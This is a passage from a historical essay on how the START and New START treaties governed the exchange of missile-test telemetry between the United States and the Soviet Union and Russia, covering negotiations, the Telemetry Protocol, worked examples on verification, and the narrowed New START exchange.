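Soviet leaders also wanted the treaty for other reasons. In the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990), the chief task given to Soviet negotiators for talks in May 1990 was to prepare the treaty's main provisions for a coming summit. They were also to press for American political support for large joint economic projects. Yuri Nazarkin, the Soviet negotiator, told the closing session in 1991 that the treaty would eventually free resources his country badly needed for civilian use. The American record of the session includes a comment that this part of the speech seemed intended for an audience in the Soviet Union.

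The Soviet armed forces were less enthusiastic. In April 1990 Nazarkin privately told Richard Burt, then the American negotiator, that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze wanted to finish quickly but the military was anxious about parts of the treaty. Burt wrote in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that the military might try to take back other concessions if talks on cruise missiles failed. Nazarkin had an interest in making his government's concessions look fragile, but American officials also expected Soviet hardliners to resist.

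These sources better explain why Moscow wanted a treaty than why it accepted the telemetry provisions. One likely attraction was that Soviet analysts would receive American recordings in return, along with the information needed to read them.

### Hiding a signal without encrypting it

A ban on encryption alone would have been easy to get around. The 1987 joint statement provided for access only to telemetry "broadcast during missile flight", so it did not cover encapsulated data. The table lists encapsulation and other ways of keeping telemetry from a listener.

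| Method | How it works | What a rule has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | A recorder on the missile stores the data for the testers to recover | Broadcast the measurements |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns the signal in radio noise | Do not interfere with reception |
| Narrow beaming | The missile aims its signal at the testers' own receivers | Broadcast in nearly all directions |
| Weak transmission | The missile sends too little power for a distant listener | Keep the signal strong enough to receive |
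| Undisclosed format | The signal is not secretly coded, but the listener has no key to its channels | Explain the format and the measurements |

Jamming was already a concern because of the allegations about American satellites in the 1980s. Narrow beaming was less familiar but easy to define. In a joint statement at the closing session, the two sides said they were banning it to ensure "near-omnidirectional radiation" of telemetry.

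Weak transmission was harder to regulate, because a test engineer may choose a small transmitter for ordinary reasons, such as saving weight and battery power. That choice is hard to distinguish from concealment. Transmitter power matters more at long distances, because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. A satellite 36,000 km away receives a signal about 1,300 times weaker than a ship 1,000 km away does. If the testers cut their transmitter's power from ten watts to one, the satellite needs an antenna with ten times the area to receive the same amount of power.

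The signal's bandwidth and modulation (how the transmitter puts the data onto the radio wave) also affect how easily a listener can recover the data. A treaty that set only a minimum power would leave the testing side free to change both.

### One watt

In the autumn of 1990 American officials were considering a minimum broadcast power of one watt. The main objections came from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. Its director, Martin Faga, explained them to the head of the CIA in *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990). Faga wanted each side to continue its "current practices" in broadcasting, which covered other features of the signal as well as its power. He also wanted the two sides to exchange recordings, in case the conditions for collecting signals changed.

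Faga worried about cost as well as monitoring, and warned that the issue could become major when the Senate considered the treaty. The Senate intelligence committee had already raised concerns about whether the United States could monitor START. It had insisted on continuing a programme (its name is still secret) that Faga's office had recommended ending.

Faga's objection suggests that Soviet missiles were transmitting at well over one watt, since otherwise the Americans would have lost little by accepting a one-watt minimum. This is an inference, because the relevant passages are still secret. The office also sent the CIA's arms control staff a paper on the difficulty of collecting one-watt signals and another on what Soviet delegates had recently said in Geneva about their telemetry. *DNRO Input on START Delegation Questions on "One Watt"* (Rodgers, 1990) describes both papers, but the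 released file contains nothing legible from either.

### The memorandum of November 1990

In late November the White House staff asked more specifically which parameters of Soviet missiles' telemetry signals the intelligence agencies would want the treaty to specify, if the United States were to define them. Soviet experts were due in about ten days, and the staff wanted to be ready for detailed technical talks. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) contains the office's reply and its cover sheet.

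The intelligence agencies disagreed about whether to hold such talks. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's arms control staff, was still arguing for "current practices". Admiral William Studeman, the head of the NSA, had recommended negotiating detailed technical parameters from the start. The satellite office sided with MacEachin but answered the question anyway. According to the cover sheet, its specialists named four parameters and stressed that precise definitions would be important if the United States chose to negotiate them. The parameters were meant to give analysts the error rates they wanted in a high percentage of tests. When a digital signal is weak, a receiver mistakes some ones for zeros and zeros for ones, and too many errors make a measurement useless.

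The government withheld the four parameters and their values from the copy it released in 2019. According to the legible part, Soviet practices at the time allowed American satellites to collect data that was "adequate but not robust", both over the length of a test and from one launch to the next.

The office preferred a treaty with three connected parts:

- Both sides would maintain practices "sufficient" for the other to monitor the agreement, and "current practices" in power and modulation would define what was sufficient.
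- They would regularly exchange data, including recordings. The office called this an "enhancement", so it still expected satellites to do the main work.
- They would hold technical discussions whenever a change in conditions made it harder to monitor the treaty.

The released text does not fully explain the preference for current practices, but secrecy is a likely reason. A list of minimum values would have shown Soviet engineers roughly how strong a signal American satellites needed, and they could have designed new transmitters to stay just above that level. By asking the Soviet Union to continue its current practices, the United States disclosed only that it could manage with existing signals.

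"Sufficient" alone would have had the same weakness as "impedes" in SALT II, because only the listener knows what is sufficient. Tying it to current practices made compliance much easier to check, since American analysts could compare a new signal with recordings of earlier ones, and Soviet engineers knew exactly what they had been transmitting. But the definition gave little guidance for a new missile, which had no earlier practice to maintain. It would also have preserved a level of collection that the office considered less than robust.

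### What the Americans wanted to hide

The American government had its own reasons to limit disclosure. Early in 1990 it was working on a separate "data denial agreement" with the Soviet Union. Under the draft, neither side could encrypt telemetry from active missile types that it had converted into space launchers, but each could still encrypt telemetry from a limited number of research rockets.

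Some American officials saw a loophole that would let the Soviet Union put the upper stages of an active missile on a research rocket and test improvements to them with encrypted telemetry. They suggested closing it by extending the agreement to every stage of every ballistic missile. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Data Denial Agreement Implications* (1990), Faga objected that this might affect START's inspection rules, under which inspectors at suspect sites would look only for first stages. If inspectors could look for smaller upper stages too, the risk to American spy satellites would grow, presumably because inspectors could demand to see inside smaller buildings and containers. Faga thought it might be better to leave the loophole open.

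Two weeks later the office asked for another exemption. It planned to use motors similar to the Minuteman III's third stage to push satellites into higher orbits, and wanted to exempt payload telemetry from the agreement, at least after the payload had separated from the final booster. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Data Denial Agreement* (1990) acknowledges that exempting the payload's telemetry from launch onwards could make covert Soviet development easier.

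The Pentagon and the Energy Department, which designs American warheads, had more to lose from the exchange of missile data. After meeting their representatives on 6 December 1990, Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, circulated an agreed American approach. Each side would hand over a recording of every flight and enough information to convert the data into physical units. But this information would exclude measurements made inside reentry vehicles, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*.

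A government could use that exclusion to hide other data by labelling it as reentry vehicle data. Scowcroft asked the agencies to study two remedies. One would allow a side to withhold the key only for signals sent after the vehicle separated from the missile. The other would limit how much data a side could label this way before separation, for example by quantity or data rate.

On a small number of flights a year, each side could also withhold information about a serious, unexpected fault and evidence of whether its engineers had fixed it. It would have to explain its reasons, and could never withhold what the other side needed to follow the missile's acceleration and the separation of its stages and reentry vehicles. Scowcroft did not record which department had asked for this exception. Soviet engineers may have been protecting much the same kind of information in July 1978, when they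 encrypted telemetry from a test of a troublesome SS-18 warhead.

### From the December offer to the signing

The Americans gave the Soviets a version of this plan during the ministerial talks of 7 to 12 December. It included an acceleration profile for each flight, with a precision of at least 0.1 m/s² and at least five readings a second. In the invented example, if the two readings were off by 0.1 m/s² in opposite directions, the estimated throw-weight would change by about 66 kg, or less than 2 percent. Uncertainty about propellant flow and the weight of the empty stage would then matter much more than uncertainty about acceleration.

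The plan froze transmission practices as they stood on 1 December 1990, for five years or perhaps three, while the treaty commission negotiated common practices. If the negotiations failed, either side could adopt the other's practices. This option was probably a response to the complaint that a freeze could leave the two sides with unequal rights. The State Department's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990* reports that the department's historians found no records of the START discussions at Houston, so it is unclear how the Soviet delegation answered.

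By June 1991 "data denial" was one of three especially stubborn issues. In *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, Bush proposed two principles: each side must be able to acquire the other's data, and each must help the other interpret it. Scowcroft told Bush that the new American proposal gave the Soviets more latitude than the last one. When reporters asked whether the technical details could wait for a joint commission, Bush said "we've got to make progress" on encryption first, according to the George H.W. Bush Library.

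In *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, Gorbachev agreed that access to telemetry was "directly linked" to strict verification and promised to send specialists. American officials noted with approval in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991) that he had not asked to defer the issue. After talks in Washington in mid-July, Brooks reported in a State Department telegram of 18 July that the telemetry article and protocol were drafted and that he expected the Soviets to accept them readily.

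The two sides took slightly longer to agree on what counted as a new type of missile. Under SALT II, the Americans had worried that the Soviet Union would pass off new missiles as old ones. START had different rules for existing and future types, so they now worried about the reverse. The Soviets wanted to keep SALT II's 5 percent margin for throw-weight. The Americans at first refused to include throw-weight, because it would cause the same "ambiguities and compliance concerns" as before. Bush then offered 30 percent, together with a 5 percent change in first-stage length, and Gorbachev replied with 15. They settled on 21 percent over lunch in London in July, according to Rowny's memoir for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. With that margin, a measurement error of a few percent could no longer make an old missile count as new.

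Brooks and Nazarkin initialled the treaty on 29 July. In one of their joint statements, the two sides agreed that the interpretive data each would supply was "necessary to verify compliance". Vance had spent three days in 1978 trying to get Gromyko to admit something similar. The two sides also agreed that neither had to identify measurements outside a set list. In December the Americans had asked for the designation and location of every measurement in the signal, except those made inside reentry vehicles, so they accepted less information for interpreting the recordings than they had sought.

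## 1991 to 2009: what START made each side hand over

SALT II had restricted encryption only when it "impedes" verification. START required each side to give the other "full access" to its telemetry, with a few exceptions. After every test flight of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile, the testing side had to hand over recordings of what the missile had broadcast, a description of how the data was laid out, and a table of the missile's acceleration. It had to name only the channels that bore on a short list of facts and could keep the names and units of the rest secret.

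### Open broadcast

Article X of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) required each side to take measurements on board during every test flight and broadcast all of them. It also banned any action that denied the other side full access to them. A government complaining about a hidden channel therefore no longer had to show that the channel mattered for verification.

The treaty also weakened the defence that a government had not meant to hinder verification. START's general rule on concealment, in Article IX, drops the word "deliberate" used in SALT II. It keeps the word "impede", but telemetry has a separate, stricter rule.

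The testing side still decided what to measure. According to the official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, neither side had to make any particular measurement, even one needed to work out acceleration. A government could therefore keep a fact about its missile secret by not measuring it, but its own engineers would then have to do without the measurement too.

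Article X also prohibited broadcasting data about the stages or the bus from a reentry vehicle. Without this ban, engineers could have hidden engine data by sending it through the reentry vehicle's transmitter, because the recipient got no key to that telemetry. Scowcroft had worried about this kind of mislabelling in December 1990.

START did not enter into force until December 1994. The Soviet Union had broken up, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited some of its strategic weapons, first had to ratify the treaty and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But when START was signed, each side separately stated that it would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from its missile tests within 120 days, by 28 November 1991. The promise to stop jamming lends some support to press reports from the 1980s that the Soviet Union had jammed American satellites, though the promise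 may only have been a precaution.

### Tapes of every flight

The details are in a separate agreement, the Telemetry Protocol. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) includes the treaty commission's later changes. The testing side originally had 50 days after a flight to deliver the tapes through diplomatic channels, and the commission extended this to 65. The tapes had to contain all the telemetry the missile broadcast and any encapsulated recordings the testers recovered.

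Tapes were useful even though the broadcasts were open, because the testers had receivers in much better places and could record signals from the launch pad, which American ground stations rarely picked up. The testing side could send copies of its tapes and could merge several stations' recordings of the same signal into one.

Each tape came with a summary that gave the type of missile, the date, the recording speed, the contents of each track and the radio frequency. The summary also had to identify any periods when the recording was poor or missing, and explain them where possible.

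If the recipient found a tape incomplete or too poor to process, it had 45 days to complain. The testing side then had 30 days, later 45, to send a better copy or explain why it could not. Under the original deadlines, the recipient might wait 125 days after a flight for an answer. If the time allowed for complaints stayed the same, the later changes raised this to 155 days, about five months. That is a long wait, but short compared with the years it takes to develop a new type of missile.

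A side could always claim that its recorder had failed, and the Protocol allowed it to give an explanation instead of a new tape. The recipient could then check the claim only against what its own listening posts had picked up. If it was still dissatisfied, it could raise the matter in the treaty commission.

### The key to the tapes

By the 1990s both sides used digital recordings. A digital telemetry signal is a series of ones and zeros, which engineers group into words and then into frames. A fixed pattern of bits marks where each frame begins. A listener who doesn't know the length of the words and the order of the measurements has to work out the layout before reading any values.

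START required the side testing a missile to supply the layout of its telemetry as part of the interpretive data. That side had to state the number of bits in a word, words in a frame and frames per second, and where every measurement appeared in the data throughout the flight. It also had to explain how the bits represented each number, including negative numbers, and any compression or error correction. These rules covered everything the missile broadcast except telemetry from reentry vehicles.

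The testing side also had to give the names of some measurements and the factors for converting them into physical units, but only where the recipient needed them to determine:

- the acceleration of the stages and the bus
- when the stages and the bus separated
- when the missile commanded each reentry vehicle to separate, and when it actually released one

For any other measurement, the Protocol required the testing side to give only a "designation". According to the American commentary, this had to identify the measurement but did not have to be a name, so a label such as "P47" would be enough.

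### An invented frame

Suppose a missile sends 100 frames a second, each containing 128 eight-bit words. That is 128 × 8 × 100 = 102,400 bits a second. Its engineers have arranged each frame as follows.

| Words | Contents | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Pattern marking the start of the frame | Location and purpose |
| 3 | Frame counter | Location and purpose |
| 4–9 | Acceleration along three axes, two words each | Every value, the names and the conversion factors |
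| 10 | Signals marking separations and warhead releases | Every value and the names |
| 11–128 | 118 other measurements, one word each | Every value, its location, its number format and an arbitrary label |

Word 47 of the telemetry records the pressure in the engine's combustion chamber, and at one moment it contains the bits 11000110. The recipient knows the order of the bits and that the number cannot be negative, so it can read the value as 198. It can read the values recorded every hundredth of a second in the same way for the whole flight. But the testing side doesn't have to disclose that word 47 is a pressure, or what pressure 198 represents.

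Only seven of the 128 words in the frame come with names and, where necessary, conversion factors. The 118 unnamed measurements make up 92 percent of the frame. If the engines and the bus operate for a total of five minutes, the recipient gets about 3.5 million readings with no explanation of what they measure.

START let the testing side conceal what the values meant, but not the values themselves, which encryption would have hidden. The recipient could therefore compare the named channels with the unnamed ones, which gave it some way to check that the testing side had sorted them honestly. SALT II had provided no such check. If the acceleration channel showed a smooth burn while the values in dozens of other channels jumped, the recipient would have good reason to ask questions.

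### What the unnamed channels disclosed

The missing names probably did little to protect information about the engines. Brandwein's analysts had identified many channels without a key, and START's recipients had an advantage over them because they received the acceleration channel already converted into physical units. By comparing the other channels with it, they could easily recognise P47 as chamber pressure.

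Working out the units would be harder, but an analyst can learn a good deal without them. Suppose another unnamed channel reads 224 when the missile is on the pad and falls steadily to 14 at shutdown. It looks like the level in a propellant tank. If the gauge's scale starts at zero and the tank has straight sides, the analyst can divide 14 by 224, which cancels the conversion factor, and find that about 6 percent of the propellant was left over.

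Comparing flights would reveal more. The US State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the Protocol, let the testing side refer to interpretive data it had already supplied, so a missile might well keep the same frame layout for years. If P83 was flat on nine flights and jumped just before the tenth missile went off course, a foreign analyst would have a clue to what had gone wrong, even without knowing what P83 measured. Design faults are among the things a military most wants to hide, and no START limit depended on them.

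The Protocol does not require the testing side to keep the same label for a measurement from flight to flight, so the testing side could have relabelled every measurement each time. But the recipient could still have matched measurements by their position in the frame, unless the testing side moved them too.

Other channels were probably much harder for the recipient to interpret. A temperature that drifts by one or two counts could come from almost anywhere on the missile. The guidance computer may broadcast the results of its own calculations, which need not resemble any simple physical quantity. Guidance data bear on accuracy, which START did not limit. Telemetry from the reentry vehicles was even harder to interpret because the recipient did not get its format. The arrangement therefore protected guidance and warheads much more than engines.

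### The acceleration profile

Each flight's acceleration table covered all the stages and the bus, in three dimensions. As in the American offer of December 1990, it had a precision better than 0.1 m/s² and at least five readings a second. For five minutes of flight, such a table needs only 4,500 numbers (5 readings × 3 dimensions × 300 seconds), compared with 3.8 million words in the invented telemetry.

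The testing side had to calculate the profile from all the relevant measurements it had made, whether on board the missile or from outside it. If these were not precise enough, it had to produce the best profile it could. According to the American commentary, if it had no relevant measurements, it still had to provide a profile based on engineering estimates.

The profile had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last procedure for releasing a reentry vehicle. If the bus stopped responding to control signals, the testing side could end the profile earlier but had to give this as the reason. A bus could in theory start manoeuvring again after eleven seconds, but the recipient could check the tapes for this. The testing side had to explain the acceleration channels for as long as the missile kept broadcasting, even though both sides accepted that data from an uncontrolled bus might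 be useless for verification.

To convert the profile into a weight in kilograms, the recipient still needed an absolute quantity such as fuel flow, and START did not require either side to identify the channel that carried it. But the two sides also declared their missiles' weights and exhibited each type of missile so that inspectors could confirm its technical characteristics. The treaty commission also agreed on procedures for weighing missiles, according to a list from the US Defense Department.

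### The exceptions

Article X allowed each side to encapsulate or encrypt some measurements on up to eleven test flights a year. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a bus. A flight that used both practices counted twice, so a side that always combined them was limited to five such flights a year. The Protocol limited each practice further.

| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
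|---|---|---|
| Which missiles | Any type | Former and retired types, plus two flights a year of one existing type |
| Which data | Measurements from reentry vehicles | Data about the front section or objects on it, such as cameras and sensors |
| When | While plasma surrounds the reentry vehicle | After separation from the bus, or from the final stage if there is no bus |
| Special case | Minuteman II could encapsulate reentry vehicle data throughout the flight | None |

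Encapsulation was partly a physical necessity. When a reentry vehicle hits the atmosphere, a layer of charged particles forms around it and blocks radio signals, so engineers who want data from this part of the flight have to record it on board.

The Minuteman II exemption benefited only the United States. Engineers had designed the missile to record its reentry vehicle data for the whole flight, and the American commentary says redesigning it would have been difficult and expensive.

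A side that wanted to encrypt tests of an existing missile had to announce the type at least 30 days before the first such flight. It could not switch to a different type until it had retired the announced type. It could never encrypt data about the stages or the bus. This ruled out heavy encryption like that of the SS-25 tests.

The testing side still had to hand over tapes of encrypted broadcasts, although the recipient could not read the encrypted part.

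### Checking the tapes against the broadcast

A government could try to mislead the other side by altering a tape before sending it. But it had already broadcast the original data, and it didn't know exactly how much of it the other side had recorded.

Even a poor interception could expose a forgery. Suppose an American ship receives the invented signal with one bit in every thousand wrong. That is about 102 errors a second spread over 128 words, or fewer than one per word each second. If someone has altered P47 on the tape, that word will differ from the intercepted copy up to 100 times a second. An analyst can distinguish this pattern from radio noise without knowing what P47 measures.

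The weakness of this method is that listeners rarely record the whole flight. If they record a fifth of each flight and the forger alters one short passage chosen at random, the forgery has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. The chance of escaping ten times in a row is only about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). But a well-informed forger would alter the first seconds after launch, which would be much safer because the missile is still below the horizon of every foreign ground station.

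Radar tracking provided another check on the telemetry. Suppose a side wanted to make the 4,000 kg payload in the earlier invented example look like 3,600 kg. A lighter missile accelerates faster, so that side would have to raise the reported acceleration at shutdown from 50 to about 53.8 m/s². Over the 84-second burn, the false readings would add about 126 m/s to the missile's apparent speed. Radars that had tracked the real missile could reveal the difference.

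Encapsulated data was the hardest to authenticate because nobody outside could receive it. The Protocol therefore required the reentry vehicle, when possible, to broadcast the measurements it made before and after the plasma phase, and to rebroadcast some of those it recorded during that phase. According to the American commentary, one purpose of these broadcasts was to check that the tapes were authentic. But neither side had to install a transmitter solely for these broadcasts, and a vehicle that hit the ground while still surrounded by plasma could not rebroadcast anything.

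### Machines for playing the tapes

Each side needed suitable equipment to play the other's tapes, so the Protocol required both to demonstrate their tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing, which again meant by 28 November 1991. The two governments agreed on how to conduct the demonstrations only on 26 November, in letters reproduced in the US State Department's *JCIC Correspondence* (1991). Each side had to submit its list of observers at least three days before they arrived, so the demonstrations almost certainly missed the deadline.

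Up to 17 observers could attend. The hosts had to show a sample of each type of tape, answer every question about playing it, and let the visitors take the tapes home. Tapes of broadcast telemetry had to represent a flight from launch to impact. The hosts also had to provide a sample acceleration profile and sample interpretive data for one of their modern missiles, but these didn't have to match the tapes. Each side could therefore show how its interpretive data would work without handing over the data needed to interpret the tapes it gave away.

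The two sides then gave each other playback equipment, which the US State Department's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback* lists down to the connecting cables. Russia was to supply two magnetic tape recorders and a unit for converting their signals, and the United States was to supply a tape recorder and a time-code reader. As a gesture of goodwill, the United States also agreed to provide a receiver, demodulators and other equipment for turning a recorded radio signal back into bits.

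In August 1992 the Americans demonstrated more equipment in Washington, including a Panasonic video cassette recorder and an RCA colour monitor, and Russia asked for it the next month. Russia demonstrated two more recording systems in Moscow in January 1993 and agreed to supply those too.

The supplier paid for the equipment and sent a team to install it. The recipient paid for any training, maintenance and spare parts. The manuals could be in the supplier's language. The recipient could not pass the equipment on to any country outside the treaty. Under a later annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, either side could send up to 14 people to the other's territory for training or repairs.

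### Limits on publication

Another annex, the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, prohibited each side from publishing the other's tapes, interpretive data or acceleration profiles without the other's agreement. Each side could still publish its own data. The annex did not affect how governments shared the data with officials who needed it to carry out the treaty.

Article VIII of START gave each side the right to publish most of the data they had exchanged as of September 1990, including the missiles' basic specifications. Outsiders could therefore compare the declared throw-weights of the SS-13 and the SS-25, but they could not check those figures against telemetry from START flights.

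The annex protected each side's missile secrets from third countries and the public, but could do little to protect them from the other side. An American official who read a Russian tape to check compliance could also learn about the missile's engine, and Russia could not find out what the official did with that knowledge.

### The treaty commission at work

After the Soviet Union broke up, START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had five members: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It could change the Telemetry Protocol without a formal treaty amendment, as long as the change did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. Rules adopted in October 1992, which appear in the US State Department's *JCIC Agreements*, normally gave a member that had not signed an agreement 30 days to object. If it did not reply, the others could treat that as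 consent.

Of the commission's 55 numbered agreements, nine concerned telemetry.

| Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | Listed the playback equipment each side would supply |
| 11 | Set out when an acceleration profile could end and allowed references to earlier interpretive data |
| 17 | Restricted publication |
| 18 | Arranged training, maintenance and spare parts |
| 26 | Dropped track numbers and data formats from the summaries of encrypted recordings |
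| 35 | Extended the deadline for tapes, interpretive data and acceleration profiles from 50 to 65 days |
| 41 | Extended the deadline for answering a complaint about a tape from 30 to 45 days |
| 48 | Covered playback equipment demonstrated after the treaty entered into force |

Most of the nine changes were routine administration. The longer deadlines suggest that governments found the original ones hard to meet. None of the changes altered which measurements the testing side had to name.

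Russia had built a space launcher called Start from the three stages of the SS-25 and two new ones. In September 1995 the commission confirmed that a space rocket using the first stage of a treaty-limited missile was subject to START's rules for that missile. Any change to the rocket's telemetry requirements would have to go through the commission, according to the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*.

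The same statement exempted space rockets that used only a missile's upper stages. This exemption resembled the loophole for research rockets that Faga had suggested leaving open in 1990.

### Complaints about the data

By 1996 governments regularly asked each other about the telemetry they had received. The US Defense Department's *Coordinated Plenary Statements by the United States Representative* (1996), from the closing meeting of the commission's fourteenth session on 30 October, describes the established procedure. A government that received a poor or incomplete tape sent a standard notification, Format 81, through the centres the two countries used to exchange treaty messages, or through equivalent links with the other three members. The reply came through diplomatic channels.

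The Protocol had set no procedure for complaints about inadequate interpretive data or acceleration profiles. The members also agreed to raise and answer these questions through diplomatic channels as quickly as possible, but put off setting deadlines until they had more experience. A testing side could therefore take longer to explain unclear interpretive data than to replace a bad tape, although the recipient might need both to read the telemetry.

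The members even had to settle who paid for the tapes. START set the price at zero dollars, but some bills had included a charge. They decided that future and unpaid bills should list the price as zero, and that nobody would get a refund.

The 1996 statement does not give the number of complaints or identify who made them, and it contains no accusation of a violation. The commission met in confidence, so its published statements might not reveal a more serious dispute. Still, these questions were much easier to discuss than those of the 1980s, because a government could point to an unreadable minute on a tape and ask for a better copy without disclosing what its satellites could pick up.

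START expired on 5 December 2009. Shortly before, according to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Jon Kyl said that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian strategic forces, and that Russia would lose information about American ones. He was referring to all of START's verification measures, including inspections. Telemetry was affected slightly earlier because each side had 65 days to deliver its tapes, so recordings of flights after 1 October were not due before the treaty ended.

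## 2009 to 2026: New START's limited exchange and its end

Russia and the United States began negotiating a replacement for START in 2009, several months before it expired. Russia wanted the new treaty to end the telemetry exchange, and the United States wanted to keep some of it. Under New START, which entered into force in February 2011, each side had to hand over recordings of only a few flights a year and could encrypt all its other tests. In practice, each side handed over recordings of one flight a year. The exchange stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in 2026.

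### Why Russia wanted to stop

START's rules were the same for both sides, and each had to hand over tapes of every flight. But by 2009 the tapes were more useful to the United States than to Russia, because Russia was developing new missiles to replace Soviet-era ones, such as the RS-24 mobile ICBM, while the United States was only rebuilding existing missiles, such as the Trident D-5 submarine missile. Collina's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear*, an Arms Control Association report from early 2010, says Russian officials called the requirements burdensome and unequal because the United States had no telemetry to report.

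That was an exaggeration. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States was still occasionally testing older missiles, and START covered those too. But Russian analysts already had years of Trident tapes and would learn little from another, while American analysts would learn more from each RS-24 tape because the missile was still new to them.

Russia also objected that the United States was testing interceptors for its missile defences and did not have to share any data from those tests. Legally, this objection was weak because START limited offensive weapons. New START also excludes missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects not on the earth's surface, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

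Telemetry did matter to missile defence, though, because an engineer designing an interceptor would want to know how fast a missile accelerates and how its bus releases warheads and decoys. Telemetry from Russia's new missiles could therefore help the Americans improve their defences, while Russia learned nothing about the interceptors.

### Why the Americans wanted to keep it

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said when New START was announced that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify it. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was because the treaty did not limit throw-weight or use flight tests to decide how many warheads to count for each missile.

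START had assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors checked the warhead count by visiting a base, choosing one missile and looking at its front section. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year.

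Some officials still wanted the data. American intelligence agencies had found START's telemetry exchange useful, according to the Congressional Research Service, although press sources claimed that new, mostly classified tracking technology could do the same job. Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the "expectation has always been" that the new treaty would include telemetry to build confidence.

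The Senate's approval was also uncertain. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, said in January 2010 that verification would be important to the Senate's decision. He quoted Gates, who as CIA director in 1992 had called START's verifiability the key to Senate consent.

Lugar was speaking about verification in general. A letter that circulated in Congress in 2007 argued more specifically for keeping START's measures because they supported American security "by giving insight into Russia's arsenal of nuclear weapons". Its signatories valued the measures partly because they disclosed more than the United States needed to judge compliance.

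Telemetry could still help in estimating how many warheads Russia could add if it decided to break the treaty's limits. The formula that American negotiators proposed in 1990 would have counted a powerful missile with light reentry vehicles as carrying several warheads, however few it had flown with. Under New START, the same missile counts as carrying one warhead if Russia loads only one. An inspector can confirm that there is one, but learns little about how many more the missile could lift. An estimate of throw-weight from telemetry would help to determine that number.

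The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Although the treaty permitted nearly all telemetry encryption, the Senate still attached a condition requiring the president to report every year on how far either side had encrypted telemetry or otherwise impeded its collection, and on how useful the exchanges had been. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) reproduces the condition.

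### The compromise of January 2010

The negotiators in Geneva could not settle the issue by themselves. In mid-January 2010 James Jones, President Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, flew to Moscow to discuss verification, including telemetry. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, approved a deal in principle by telephone on 27 January. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, went to Geneva a few days later to help draft the text.

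The first press reports seemed to contradict each other. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had agreed to share data from flight tests, and McClatchy Newspapers reported that the United States had agreed to drop the ban on encryption. Collina's sources said both were partly right, because the leaders had agreed to "split the difference". Sergey Kislyak, Russia's ambassador in Washington, told a conference in February that Russia was offering to exchange some data and remove some encryption.

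The final text required the two sides to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches each year, up to five. They agreed on the number in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's treaty commission, and each side then chose which of its own launches to share data from. Because the treaty set no minimum, the exchange depended on a new agreement every year.

The table compares these rules with START's.

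| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Every test flight of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile | An equal number for each side, at most five a year, chosen by the testing side |
| Encryption | Banned, with a few exceptions | Banned on launches offered for exchange, free on all others |
| Reentry vehicle data | Recordings handed over, without the format | Not exchanged, and free to encrypt on any flight |
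| Acceleration profile | Required for every flight | Not required |
| Measurements the testing side must name | Those needed to determine acceleration, separations and warhead releases | The command that separates the bus, or the first other payload, from the final stage |
| Deadline | 50 days after the flight, later 65 | 60 days after the yearly decision on the number of launches |
| Explanation of the data format | Could refer to an earlier flight | Complete for each flight |
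| Playback equipment | Supplier pays | Recipient pays |

New START was stricter than START on one small point, since a side could no longer refer to the interpretive data from an earlier flight. It required much less on almost everything else.

### Deciding which flights to leave readable

A side could not encrypt a flight and then offer it for exchange in the normal way, so it had to plan ahead. The treaty's telemetry annex, in the US Department of Defense's copy, sets out the procedure:

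1. Before a launch, the testing side decides whether it "intends to consider" handing over the telemetry.
2. If it does, its launch notification has to give the radio frequencies and the modulation method. It may not encrypt the data that could be exchanged, or deny access to the signal in any other way.
3. If it does not, it may hide the telemetry by any method.
4. The following year, the two sides agree on a number of launches, and each chooses that many.

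Naming the frequencies made it easier for the other side to record the broadcast and compare it with the recording it later received. This kept START's main safeguard against forged tapes. The testing side could also nominate more flights than it handed over recordings for, and the other side could read the broadcasts from those extra flights too.

But a government that expected to exchange one recording had to leave only one flight's telemetry readable. It might leave a second flight's readable as a spare, in case the first test failed. After the first yearly decision, both sides had good reason to expect the number to stay at one.

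The new rule was much easier to apply than SALT II's, because the legality of encryption now depended on what the testing side had put in its launch notification rather than on what the listening side needed. If Russia named the frequencies and then encrypted the signal, the United States could complain without explaining what its analysts needed.

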